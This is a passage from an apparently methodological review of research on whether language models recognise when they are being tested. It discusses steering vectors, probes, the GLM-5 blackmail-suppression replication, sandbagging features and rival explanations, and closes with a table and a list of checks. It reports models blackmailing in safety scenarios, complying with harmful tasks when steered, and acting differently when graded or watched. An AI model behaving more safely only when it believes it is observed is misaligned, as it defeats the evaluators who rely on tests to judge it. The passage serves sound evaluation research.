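Unrelated vectors may undermine the second claim even more. The UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's suppression experiment on GLM-5, an open-weight model. According to the news site gentic.news, vectors for unrelated subjects, including one about shelf placement, changed the blackmail rate as much as the vectors for evaluation awareness did. More blackmail after suppression would therefore not show that evaluation awareness had been preventing it. Almost any large enough disturbance might have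 had the same effect, much as steering in random directions made models comply with harmful requests in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments.

The GLM-5 result shows that a system card needs to report the spread of effects from many control vectors, including meaningful but unrelated ones. Random vectors of equal length, which Luo and colleagues describe as the usual control, could miss the problem. Claude may respond differently from GLM-5, so the result doesn't establish what happened in Claude.

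### Different meanings of "test"

Even a vector that beats every control might represent something narrower or broader than the idea of being tested. A test can mean that someone is grading the model, or that the situation is fictional and nobody will be harmed, and these can have opposite effects on compliance. Nayan and colleagues added different statements to harmful requests. On average across 35 models, saying that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, and saying that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by up to 30 percentage points.

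Steering Llama towards "evaluation" increased its compliance, so the vector acted more like the hypothetical statement than the grader statement. The vector may represent the absence of real consequences. This evidence is only suggestive, because the figures for the grader statement are averages over many models and the steering result comes from one model.

*Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* reports high cosine similarity between its vectors for human and automated graders, and suggests that they may share a direction for the presence of any grader. Steering towards a human grader reduced misaligned behaviour. Suppressing such a vector in a safety test might therefore remove the model's expectation of oversight, as well as or instead of its recognition that the scenario is artificial.

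Abdelnabi and Salem also found that steering strongly controlled what models said about tests, but its effect on how safely they behaved varied between models. They steered by editing weights aligned with their probe. Steering towards awareness raised the share of QwQ-32B's reasoning that showed evaluation awareness from 17.7% to 57.9%, and steering away lowered it to 0.8%. On tasks that required tools, steering towards awareness made models carry out more of the harmful hypothetical tasks. But steering Qwen3-32B away from awareness doubled the number of harmful tasks it carried out when the data looked real.

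### Sink positions

Nguyen and colleagues averaged probe scores over all tokens, so the first token could have made the scores depend on prompt length. But length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.584, so it can't explain the probe's 0.816. Attention sinks at newlines or full stops could still contribute, and recalculating the averages without those tokens would test this.

Sinks could also affect steering. Heidari and colleagues scaled their vectors by the average activation length over all positions, including the first token and padding (blank tokens that make prompts equally long). If ordinary activations have length 64 and the first token's has length 1,000, the average over 50 tokens is about 83. A nominal strength of 0.8 then adds a vector of length 66, slightly longer than an ordinary activation. They acknowledge that their scale depends on prompt length and padding, but don't report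 how the results change without the sink tokens.

### Forgetting and training stages

Heidari and colleagues compared four stages of Olmo3's training: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between answers, and training to reason. They built a new direction at each stage, so they couldn't mistake a direction that had moved for one that had disappeared. During supervised fine-tuning, the direction turned by about 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 degrees in the larger one. It barely changed in later stages. The probes separated the prompts better after fine-tuning than before.

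The team concludes that fine-tuning is central to shaping the representation. But other directions may have rotated just as much, as Tsatsos found when comparing a safety direction with unrelated ones. Scores could also improve after fine-tuning because the model has become more familiar with the chat format around every prompt. Matched fine-tuning on other data would help separate these explanations.

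The steering results don't support the idea that awareness grew steadily with training either. The paper's abstract says that the effects of steering grew at every successive stage, which is true of the 7-billion-parameter model. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the effect was largest in the base version, fell after fine-tuning, and rose again with reasoning training.

### Which rivals remain

In the table, "untested" means that the studies discussed here don't report the check.

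| Rival | What it predicts | What researchers found | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset format | Ordinary requests in benchmark format look like tests to the probe | Devbunova: the standard probe flagged 94.5% of them | Whether a probe trained on varied formats works on new sources of both tests and real use |
| Push size | Effects begin only beyond the size of natural changes | Heidari and colleagues: effects at pushes up to the average activation length | Comparison with natural changes |
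| Capability loss | Accuracy moves towards guessing | Nguyen and colleagues: the best features reached about chance. Nayan and colleagues: losses of 1.2 to 3.0 points | Damage from Nguyen and colleagues' features without the sandbagging instruction |
| Control directions | Unrelated vectors change behaviour as much | This happened on GLM-5, and for one of two AUROC results on Llama | Many controls matched on off-target KL |
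| Sinks | Results change when researchers leave out sink tokens | Nguyen and colleagues: length alone gives an AUROC of 0.584 | Leaving out the sinks |
| Forgetting | Unrelated training changes the representation just as much | Heidari and colleagues: the direction turned by 34 to 44 degrees after fine-tuning | Matched fine-tuning on other data |

### The cheapest order for the checks

1. Compare the texts. Researchers can measure length and layout, and train a classifier on the words, without running the model at all.
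2. Rescore the stored activations. This covers random probe directions, choosing the layer on separate data, and leaving out sink tokens.
3. Run new prompts through the model. Requests rewritten in another format test the probe, and matched prompts show how large natural changes are. The model doesn't have to generate any answers.
4. Steer at several strengths in both directions, and measure the target behaviour and general abilities at each one.
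5. Repeat the steering with control directions. With 1,000 prompts and 20 controls from each of three families, a single setting requires 60,000 answers.
6. Train matched models, if the claim concerns what training changed.

Steering adds a lot of work. Heidari and colleagues ran 3,374 steering experiments and graded the answers for only 113 of 310 combinations of model and layer, before adding any control vectors. Checking first whether a direction only detects multiple-choice layout could save much of this work, because such a direction doesn't measure evaluation awareness.

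A failed check usually narrows a claim rather than refuting it, because each check tests one method of finding or changing a representation. Devbunova's result shows that the standard probe detected benchmark format in one model, but that model may still be able to represent being tested, and Devbunova doesn't claim otherwise. The GLM-5 result undermines the use of a changed blackmail rate as evidence for the role of evaluation awareness, but the vectors may still have suppressed that awareness. A failed check can refute a broader claim. For example, the claim that only evaluation-awareness vectors change the blackmail rate is false if even one unrelated vector has the same effect.
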